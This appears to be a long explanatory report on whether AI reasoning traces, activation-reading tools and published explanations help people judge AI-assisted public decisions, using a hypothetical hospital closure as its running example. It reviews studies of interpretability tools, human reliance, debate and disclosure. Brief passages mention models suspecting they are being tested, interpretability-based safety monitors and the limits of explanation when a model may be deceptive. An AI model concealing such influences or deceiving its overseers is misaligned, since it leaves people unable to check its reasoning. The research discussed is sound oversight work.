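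Anthropic reports many invented details in the descriptions. One description of a couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another description, of a passage on Korean historical records, cited a source the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to rely on broad themes and on claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and to confirm findings by other methods.

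Some errors may come from information the verbalizer learned in training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions from earlier verbalizers often reflected the world knowledge of the model writing them more than that of the model being studied. An Anthropic verbalizer starts as a copy of its target, which should reduce the mismatch, but it can still infer details that the activation doesn't contain. For example, a description of the hospital model's activations might mention ambulance times only because texts about closing emergency departments usually mention them.

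Longer training does not reliably make the descriptions more accurate. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on a small Qwen model and found that results on every kind of test improved at first. With further training, the descriptions became worse at naming the technique behind a mathematical answer or the period in which a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers then had another model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Using this reward in a short final phase of training made the descriptions more accurate. Using it from the start made them vague, which lowered their risk of being wrong.

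### Do the descriptions explain why?

Residents who suspect that the minister's preference affected the recommendation are asking whether it would have been different without the remark. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read a model's activations help answer such causal questions. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then predicted whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Three activation-reading tools, including a natural language autoencoder, gave the agent no advantage over reading the conversation alone.

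The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Either activations contain little information about causes, or current tools don't extract it.

Changing the prompt and running the model again works much better. Google's Gemma model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30. A full investigation of this kind costs one or two dollars and needs no access to the model's internals. The ministry could test the effect of the minister's remark in the same way, by deleting it from the prompt.

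The tools would be most useful for influences that nobody can delete from a prompt, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested, but these are also the cases where nobody can easily check the description. Karvonen and colleagues regard the tools' failure on checkable questions as a bad sign for the others. They also question how much the tools help investigators come up with ideas. They found that Claude Opus could guess the causes of four problems that Anthropic's researchers had investigated with autoencoders, including the replies in Russian, from a description of the behaviour alone. However, an investigator who already knows the cause may write a description that gives it away, and in the Russian case people did find the faulty data by using the autoencoder.

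### The laboratories change course

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and showing how those parts interact. In December 2026 it announced a shift towards safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text looked tractable. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on such tools, though Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems a year earlier, according to its post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

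Researchers at the company Goodfire are more hopeful about the original aim. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, have functions that people can describe concisely and predict. Many researchers had thought that each neuron mixed too many unrelated concepts for this. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work important but overhyped, because it doesn't show that researchers will soon understand whole models. Even with a correct label for every neuron, the ministry would still have to work out how millions of them combined to produce "Riverside".

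### Who can look inside

Reading activations requires the model's trained parameters, so outsiders can do it freely only with open-weight models. Anthropic released its code and ready-made autoencoders for several of these models, and people can try the autoencoders on the website Neuronpedia. Making a new one takes a lot of computing power. The reinforcement learning for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

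Using one also takes a lot of compute. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token of a 20,000-token chain of thought would take 10 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the number of descriptions needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. Averaging preserves information that runs through a whole passage but dilutes anything that appears at a single token. In practice, somebody has to decide which parts of the model's work to describe.

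Anyone who looks inside a closed model works for the vendor or has its permission. The vendor also trains the verbalizer, selects the passages and decides which descriptions to publish. A resident who didn't trust the vendor's reasoning summary would then be relying on the vendor's translation of the activations. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who have read about AI "thoughts" in the news will accept a description as testimony, or treat the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

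Independent researchers can get access if the company agrees. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Another, Apollo Research, says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. A similar arrangement for the hospital model would give residents a second opinion, though they couldn't repeat the analysis themselves.

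### Studying a model instead of asking it

Even a reliable description of why a model answered "Riverside" would leave the ministry dependent on the model for its next decision. An older proposal, microscope AI, would have people learn what the model knows and then decide for themselves. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Developers would train a model to predict some part of the world, and researchers would study its internals to learn the patterns it had found, rather than ask it what to do.

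If officials could gain real understanding by looking inside a model, they could test what they had learned and use it without the model, which would then no longer be an oracle. But this requires much better tools than those of December 2026. It is also slower than asking the model for an answer, so a ministry in a hurry would be tempted to skip it.

The best evidence that people can learn this way comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched the program for concepts that human players might not have. They compared its activations along the lines of play it preferred with those along worse alternatives, and treated each pattern that separated the two as a candidate concept.

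The researchers then discarded concepts that human games already reflected well. To test whether the remaining ones could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept, and dropped any that didn't help it find the right moves in new positions.

In the human study, four top grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four scored higher in the last round than in the first, by differing amounts. The players learned from examples, so nobody had to put the concepts into words.

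Four players is a very small sample. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse in the last round, all four would have improved by luck one time in 16. Some of the gain could also come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or from easier positions. A group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions would help separate these explanations. The study also doesn't show that the players went on to win more games. And grandmasters have spent their lives studying chess, so their results are weak evidence of whether a health official could learn from a model.

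*Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim et al., 2025) proposes using conversation to teach people about language models. In agentic interpretability, a model actively helps a user understand it by keeping track of what the user knows and adapting its explanations. Success is measured by how well the user understands. A model might ask a ministry official to predict which closure would cause the longest delays, find that she had forgotten about rush hour, and give her another case to try.

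The proposal depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues concede that it is less suitable for high-stakes situations where the model might be deceptive, since conversation gives a less complete picture than direct inspection. They also expect it to be hard to evaluate, because each person's responses shape the teaching.

### Subjects without a scoreboard

In the chess study, an answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero preferred. This standard is sensible because AlphaZero's victories show that its judgement is better than a grandmaster's. No model has a similar record on hospital closures. If officials agreed with a model more often after a course of lessons, they might have learned something about hospitals, or they might simply have been persuaded.

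The ministry would need to test officials on outcomes that the model doesn't decide. Suppose a model had detected that nurses at the nearest remaining hospital often resign within a year of an emergency department closing. The ministry could use the model to teach officials the warning signs from some past closures, then ask them to predict resignations after others. If they predicted better than colleagues who had studied the same closures without the model, they would have learned something useful. They could also explain the pattern to Riverside's residents, who could check it against staffing records.

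This works only for the factual parts of the decision. Staffing records can't show how much more a serious case should count than a minor one, so a lesson on that point would teach officials the model's values. Even the factual parts are hard to test, because closures are rare. With 20 past cases, the ministry might use ten for teaching and ten for testing. An official who guessed at random whether many nurses would resign would still get at least seven of the ten test cases right 17% of the time.

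## Does seeing the reasoning help people tell good advice from bad?

Rather than take lessons on hospital closures from a model, most people will read whatever reasoning the ministry publishes and decide whether to believe the recommendation. Researchers have tested how well people can judge answers this way by giving them right and wrong AI answers, varying the accompanying reasoning, and recording which answers they accepted.

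### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers need to measure the two separately, because anything that makes people more trusting tends to make them accept more bad advice as well as more good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, lists over-reliance and under-reliance separately from stated trust and overall accuracy.

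Suppose an official reads 100 AI recommendations, of which 80 are right. She accepts 60 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, so she judges 72 correctly (60 accepted and 12 rejected). If she is also shown the model's reasoning, she accepts 72 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. She then judges 78 correctly, but acts on nearly twice as many bad recommendations.

In general, let *q* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *r* the share of right answers that a person accepts and *w* the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. Then

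accuracy = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *w*).

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, use another measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = (1 − *q*) × *w* / (*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *w*).

The official's false trust rises from 8/68, or 12%, to 14/86, or 16%. It would fall below 4% if the model improved until 95% of its answers were right and she kept accepting the same shares of right and wrong answers. Low false trust can therefore result from a good model rather than careful reading.

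### Knowledge that the AI lacks

People affected by a decision often know something the model doesn't. A nurse might know that Northgate has just closed a ward. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing the model's reasoning makes people neglect such knowledge.

In an online experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings for education and experience, and a hidden formula determined whether hiring that candidate was correct. The participants and the AI both saw ten past decisions from which to work out the formula. For each new candidate, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned money for every correct decision.

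After 20 candidates, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating. One group never saw the AI's reasoning, a second saw a brief version, and a third saw an extensive version with three lines of argument that reached the same recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI before the extra fact | Agreement with the extra fact | Accuracy gained from the extra fact |
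|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the extra fact and became much more accurate. But the people who saw reasoning deferred to the AI more, even though they knew what it was missing and had already made their own decision. Brief reasoning affected agreement about as much as extensive reasoning, so a short summary may be as persuasive as a long chain of thought.

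The last column may overstate the harm of showing reasoning. It gives the change in accuracy from the first half to the second, and Chen and colleagues say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI knew as much as the participants. The smaller gain among people who saw reasoning could therefore come partly from a better start. The agreement figures combine right and wrong recommendations, but they still suggest that reasoning made people less likely to override an AI that lacked an important fact. Agreement fell by 11.5 points in the group without reasoning and by only about 9 in the other two.

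The formula guaranteed that the extra fact mattered. In real disputes, people may overrate what they happen to know. The nurse's ward, for example, might have closed for only a week. In such cases, deferring to the model could be right.

### Answers that readers can't check

Chen and colleagues' participants could work out a reasonable answer for themselves, but many residents reading about the Riverside closure could not. Palod and colleagues designed their experiment to put participants in a position like the residents'. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 were correct, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents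 for each correct judgement.

Participants were in five groups of about 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy | False trust |
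|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

People who saw the chain of thought accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy equalled that of the group that saw the two-sided format. Yet the paper's abstract describes reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative, and says that only the two-sided format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, although the paper says that reasoning traces increased it compared with showing no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute that group's high false trust to participants' limited knowledge,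 which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation.

The one-sided argument fits the warning better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so this difference could easily be chance. The apparent advantage of the two-sided format could be chance too, because a gap as large as the one between 54.2% and 46.9% would appear about three times in ten even if the format made no difference to wrong answers. The chain of thought's effect on right answers is better supported, as a gap that large would appear by chance less than one time in 30. These estimates treat every judgement as independent, but each person made eight, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the estimates suggest.

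Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written after the fact. They said yes for only 56.5% of the chains of thought, which R1 had produced while working out its answer, so people apparently prefer a tidy justification to a messier record of the reasoning.

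Participants judged cases more accurately when they found R1's chain of thought unhelpful. They judged 67% of those cases correctly and accepted the answer 36% of the time, compared with 56% and 87% when they found it helpful. R1's reasoning may have been harder to follow when it was going wrong. If so, rewriting it more clearly could remove a warning sign.

Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, which is far worse than a current model would do on most questions. Suppose the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as before. Readers of the chain of thought would then judge 72% of answers correctly, compared with 66% for readers of the two-sided format, because most mistakes would be rejections of right answers. Someone who accepted everything would judge 90% correctly. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from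 a model they knew to be good. Still, a display that encourages doubt can also lead people to reject good advice. That is easiest to justify when acting on bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice. Deciding which emergency department to close is probably such a case, since reopening one is slow and expensive.

### Hearing both sides

Experiments in which AI advisers argue with each other provide better evidence for two-sided displays. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge whether factual claims about it were true. Some read a debate between two opposing AI advisers, and others heard from a single adviser arguing for one side. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after the debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after the one-sided advice. Among people with mainstream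 views, the one-sided advice lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

A language model can write a fluent case for closing either Riverside or Hillcrest, so residents learn little from the existence of a good case for closing Riverside. Seeing both cases lets them compare the strongest points on each side, which may matter more as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier research in which judges agreed more often with stronger one-sided advisers and became less accurate as a result.

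The ministry could easily ask its model for the best case against its own recommendation and publish both. But it shouldn't assume that another AI could judge the two cases for the public. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate pushed AI judges further towards whatever belief they started with. Judges with a correct starting belief gained 2 to 8 percentage points of accuracy, while those with a mistaken one lost 5 to 9.

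A skilled writer can make even a very weak case against a recommendation look respectable, so readers of two-sided displays may treat a clear question as an open one. These averages can hide that problem. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted fewer right answers with two-sided arguments than with the chain of thought, which fits this explanation but could also be chance.

### Sources and contradictions

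Residents who read a model's arguments for and against a closure still depend on the model's account, but links to the underlying documents let them check it themselves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared links with explanations in an experiment with 308 American adults. Participants answered factual questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

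| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference could be due to chance. Sources without explanations increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

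Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened one gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who chose to click may have been more careful anyway, and even with a relevant document open, most gave the wrong answer. The researchers had found the sources to be real and mostly accurate, whereas AI systems sometimes cite documents that don't support their claims or don't exist.

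An explanation can also make people less inclined to ask questions. When Theta gave only a right answer, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 71% of the time, compared with 28% when it added an explanation.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, it answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations were inconsistent, so other features of those questions may account for some of the gap. But the result makes sense, because people can notice that two statements conflict without knowing which is true.

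This is a reason to be wary of polished reasoning summaries. If the chain of thought gives two different driving times for the same road and the summary includes only one, the summary is easier to read but omits the clue that something is wrong.

Everyday chatbot answers rarely contain sources that people can check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges from two collections of real conversations in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. About 32% of the AI's answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. The software that detected appeals to authority made mistakes, and the saved records may have lost some links that users saw, so the true gap is probably smaller. In 28.7% of the exchanges, the user's next message asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The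 records can't show how often users were right to do so, or how many looked the claim up elsewhere.

### What readers notice and what they miss

People can be good at finding errors in a model's reasoning when the reasoning is short and they can check each step. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them solutions to arithmetic, general-knowledge and logic problems. The solutions averaged about four steps, and some contained a single planted error. With plain step-by-step text, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of the sound solutions.

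Participants did worse with the format they liked best, in which the model states a plan and then carries it out. They found the planted error 57.1% of the time and reported errors in 19.2% of sound solutions. With a format that breaks the problem into smaller questions, which they rated best for locating mistakes, they found the planted error 90.5% of the time but reported errors in 20.8% of sound solutions, the highest rate for any format. The study was small, but it suggests the ministry shouldn't choose a format by asking residents which one they prefer.

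Displayed reasoning may help mainly when it gives people something new that they can test, which would explain several of the results. Lim and colleagues' participants could redo a multiplication, but most of Palod and colleagues' participants could not redo the physics. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) formalizes part of this argument by comparing how well an ideal decision-maker could do with and without an explanation, given what people already know. In one earlier experiment on judging whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations gave participants almost no useful new information, so it is unsurprising that they barely helped.

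Few people will check thousands of words of reasoning line by line. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned chains of thought into interactive diagrams with short summaries that open to reveal the original text. In a study of 18 people, the diagrams helped participants describe the model's strategy more accurately and with less effort than plain text did. But readers can understand what the model wrote without knowing whether details such as travel times are right.

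Errors of omission are especially easy to miss. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgement by an AI about a picture and a short story, along with the AI's reasoning. In some cases the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

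| Reasoning shown | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| With an important step missing | 39.4% |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% |

People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Missing steps were also the most common fault Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six current models. Some participants may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to state, so the low figure may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as an error.

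If the ministry's reasoning leaves out Northgate's beds, for example, the page contains no false or contradictory statements. The ministry could help by publishing a list of factors that such a decision normally involves, so that residents can look for what the model left out. Similar guidance helped AI checkers, which found 31% of the omissions when told to look for errors in general and 79% when given descriptions of the kinds of error to look for, with no increase in false alarms. Telling them to look specifically for omissions raised detection to 90%, but they then also flagged half of the sound reasoning.

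Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". Averaged over all the cases, 50.4% of people reported an error when the tone was hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone made no clear difference to how much people agreed with the judgement or said they trusted the system. A ministry that removed every "perhaps" from its published reasoning might therefore face fewer objections without gaining more agreement or trust.

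### Lower trust can leave behaviour unchanged

Two experiments suggest that warning people where a model is weak may have little effect on what they do. Such warnings are an obvious response if displayed reasoning can make people too trusting.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, a tool that splits an AI's answer into separate claims, matches each to evidence in scientific papers and marks the unsupported ones. It also lists relevant claims that the answer omitted. In their test, 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written drafts about Mars missions, using both PaperTrail and an ordinary interface that linked to source passages. The researchers reported less trust in the AI with PaperTrail, averaging 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22 with the ordinary interface. But they kept about as much of the AI's text, scoring 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface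 on a scale where 1 means no changes.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a cluttered new interface took up effort that participants might have spent on editing. Each task was meant to take about 20 minutes, and participants were unpaid. The scale also measures only how many words changed, so a researcher who corrected one crucial number would score almost the same as one who corrected nothing. The experiment therefore shows that distrust didn't lead to more rewriting, but not whether the final texts had fewer errors.

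Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a more direct warning. They asked 418 people in Britain to rate an AI's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Before starting, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's result. The warning had small and inconsistent effects on how closely people's trust matched the AI's real accuracy. Examples of the AI being confident or unsure also had little effect.

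People's trust didn't become better matched to the AI's accuracy over the 15 cases. But they never found out which assessments were right, so they had little to learn from. The ministry's officials don't get that feedback either.

The mismatch between people's trust in the AI and its accuracy depended far more on which cases they saw than on the warnings. This is partly because, if everyone rates an AI at 70% whatever they see, those who happened to see it do badly will be further from the truth. Saying that "the model can make mistakes" doesn't let residents know whether it made one about Riverside, so the ministry would do better to point out the weakest figure in this recommendation.

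### One reader in a short task, and a town with an opponent

Overall, two-sided arguments, visible contradictions and sources that people could open did the most to help them reject wrong answers. Plain step-by-step reasoning also helped when people could check the steps. One-sided arguments are the riskiest display, though their measured effects on wrong answers were modest.

All of these experiments tested individuals, usually for less than an hour and on questions in which they had no stake beyond a small payment. People facing a real closure have months to respond, and they can consult colleagues, request documents and time the drive to Northgate. A campaigner for Riverside has a strong reason to open every source, which most of Kim and colleagues' participants never did. The campaigner for Hillcrest will supply the other side of the argument whether or not the ministry does.

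Public scrutiny can also work when most readers miss an error, since it may take only one person to find it. Suppose ten residents independently read reasoning that is missing an important step, and each has a 39.4% chance of reporting an error, the rate Park and colleagues measured. The chance that at least one resident reports an error is more than 99%.

But people in that experiment also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound reasoning. At that rate, at least one of ten residents would object to sound reasoning 81% of the time. The ministry would receive objections in most cases, and opponents of a closure would have reason to raise weak ones too. Somebody would have to examine each objection, as the ambulance driver did by making the trip, and the minister would have to be willing to change the decision if an objection held up.

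## Does openness make the public trust AI-assisted decisions, and should it?

A minister who published the model's reasoning and changed the decision after hearing the ambulance driver's objection might hope that Riverside's residents would trust the ministry more. The residents might equally conclude that the ministry had nearly closed the wrong department on a chatbot's advice. Which reaction is right depends on whether the ministry is trustworthy, meaning honest and competent on this matter. Trust is only the residents' attitude, and it can be higher or lower than the ministry deserves.

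In the BBC's Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002, *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*) observed that institutions had never published so much about themselves, yet people said they trusted them less. She didn't find this surprising. Publication ends secrecy, but it may do little to prevent deception, which is what damages trust. People who know that everything they write will become public may write less truthfully. An official who expects the ministry to release her prompts could ask an AI a slanted question on her own phone, then type a neutral one at work.

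O'Neill wanted people to place their trust well, not simply to trust more. They can do this when they can trace a claim to a particular source and do some checking. Finding the same claim in a second newspaper doesn't count as a check, and by the same reasoning neither does getting it from a second copy of the same model. She also wanted institutions to account for themselves to people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence, instead of sending everyone a stream of performance figures.

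She was sceptical of the polls that reported a crisis of trust. People who tell a pollster they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations, and complain when the hospital delays them. But behaviour is also poor evidence of trust when people have no alternative. A Riverside resident with chest pains goes wherever the ambulance takes her, whether or not she trusts the ministry.

### Publishing the reasons or the whole process

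Openness might build trust in two ways. A ministry that explains its decisions shows residents respect, and people may accept an unwelcome result if they consider the procedure fair. Openness also lets outsiders find errors, so the ministry can improve its decisions and deserve the trust it gets. Residents can feel respected without ever opening the documents, but at least one person has to check them for errors to be found.

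Some scholars of government argue that the public should normally get the reasons for a decision and the name of whoever is responsible, but not the whole process. Full openness would also cover the technical work, the records of the system's use and the meetings where officials set its goals. Officials who are being watched may avoid asking basic questions or changing their minds, and they need to do both with a technology that few of them understand. Readers may get more material than they can absorb. Suspicious readers may decide that the published code isn't the real code, and others may be disappointed to learn how muddled ordinary decision-making is. On this view, most people can ignore the published reasons until one looks obviously wrong.

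One objection to the limited approach is that officials could invent their reasons after deciding. Its defenders reply that anyone who will have to justify a decision in public has to think about the justification before deciding. That reply is weaker for AI-assisted decisions, because a language model can write a justification in seconds, and readers may find it more helpful than the original reasoning, as Palod and colleagues' participants did.

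The defenders would still let auditors and researchers examine the process. This exception matters because residents can't tell whether the ministry's stated reasons are its real ones unless someone can compare them with the prompt and the discarded runs. The argument is also about *perceived* legitimacy, or whether people regard a decision as rightful and worth accepting. Residents could accept a closure even if it was unlawful or based on a wrong travel time.

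### What explanations do to trust

Experiments mostly support the claim that explaining an algorithm's decision matters more to people than making the algorithm accessible. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared the effects of the two in scenarios involving a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation affected trust more than access did, and some of the effect extended to trust in the human official. But the results were not consistent across the two scenarios.

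*Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replication studies, lists one replication, by Fang and colleagues (2025), and classes its outcome as mixed. Explanation raised trust, as in the original experiment, but access mattered as well. A ministry therefore shouldn't cite the original experiment as a reason to keep its records closed.

Dutch researchers tested a mock version of a system that the police use to give the public recommendations. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), a first experiment with 717 people compared explanations of the procedure, the rationale, and both together. Every version increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. After a second experiment with 1,005 people, the researchers suggested that citizens may respond to the government's effort to explain, regardless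 of what the explanation contains.

This result fits the idea that openness signals respect, but it is a problem for anyone who wants trust to depend on the quality of the reasons. The researchers did not test a false or irrelevant explanation, so the result doesn't show that any text would raise trust. It does suggest that a ministry could gain trust by explaining a decision without improving it.

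The gain may also be small. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) surveyed representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six systems in areas such as health, employment and public services. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description modestly increased people's willingness to delegate decisions to the systems. The effect came mostly from warmer attitudes and less from changes in belief, and worries about privacy persisted. General reassurance seems to help even less. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust. Their existing trust in government and privacy concerns predicted their views better.

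### When more detail reduced trust

People who say there can be too much openness often cite Kizilcec's 2016 experiment, *How Much Information?*. It studied 103 people on an online course who had graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted each grade to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly varied how much information the learners saw, then combined their ratings of the system's fairness, accuracy and related qualities into a trust score from 0 to 6.

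| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when the grade was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an explanation of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the explanation and the original peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed learners, trust rose with the explanation but fell again when they also saw the original grades. The explanation closed the trust gap between disappointed and satisfied learners, but about 40% of that change came from lower trust among satisfied learners. Across all learners, the level of detail had no significant effect on trust.

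The 103 learners were split into six groups, so each average comes from about 17 people if the groups were roughly equal in size. With groups that small, the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 would appear by chance nearly one time in ten, and the fall to 2.77 less often. The pattern is suggestive, but a ministry can't use it to decide how much to publish.

Learners would also need the original grades to check the adjustment. Kizilcec suggests that seeing these grades confused learners, who rated their own understanding lower, or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Some learners may also have had a fair complaint after seeing that their classmates had graded them higher than the algorithm did. The experiment didn't establish whether the adjusted grades were right, so we can't tell from it whether learners were wrong to lose trust.

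Riverside's residents are in the same position as the disappointed learners. A short explanation might calm them and the full figures might anger them again, but only the full figures would let them discover that the ministry had used the wrong driving time.

### The penalty for admitting AI use

All of these experiments told people about a system they already knew existed. Simply disclosing AI use can reduce trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments, all of which found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, puts the total number of participants at more than 5,000. Students' trust in a professor fell 16% when they learned that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less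 when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

Gentler wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the output, didn't remove the penalty. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to legitimacy, meaning that people see using AI as a less proper way to do the work. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) gives the same explanation.

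Other research is more mixed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) summarises studies that found similar penalties in news, and one on advertising that found both positive and negative effects. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which readers trusted articles labelled as AI-generated less, even though they rated them as accurate and fair. Listing the articles' sources reduced the effect. Researchers who found a penalty for labelled headlines thought readers had taken the label to mean that no human had supervised the work.

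Disclosing AI involvement can also raise trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when told that a language model had been involved. When they didn't know who had written a summary, they looked for robotic phrasing and words typical of AI. Many of these experts favoured disclosure on principle, so they are a poor guide to how Riverside's residents would react.

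Studies of professors and graphic designers also don't show exactly how much trust a health ministry would lose by disclosing its use of AI. But public bodies have noticed the research. Van Buren County's *The AI Transparency Trap*, an article on the Michigan county's website, says that AI already helps the county draft reports and analyse data, and warns that telling the public could make people trust the county less.

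### Why voluntary disclosure will be rare

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further when somebody else exposes the AI use. Silence is therefore a gamble. Let *c* be the trust an institution loses by disclosing, *e* the trust it loses if someone exposes it, and *p* the chance of exposure. If the institution cares only about trust, it will stay silent whenever

*p* < *c* / *e*.

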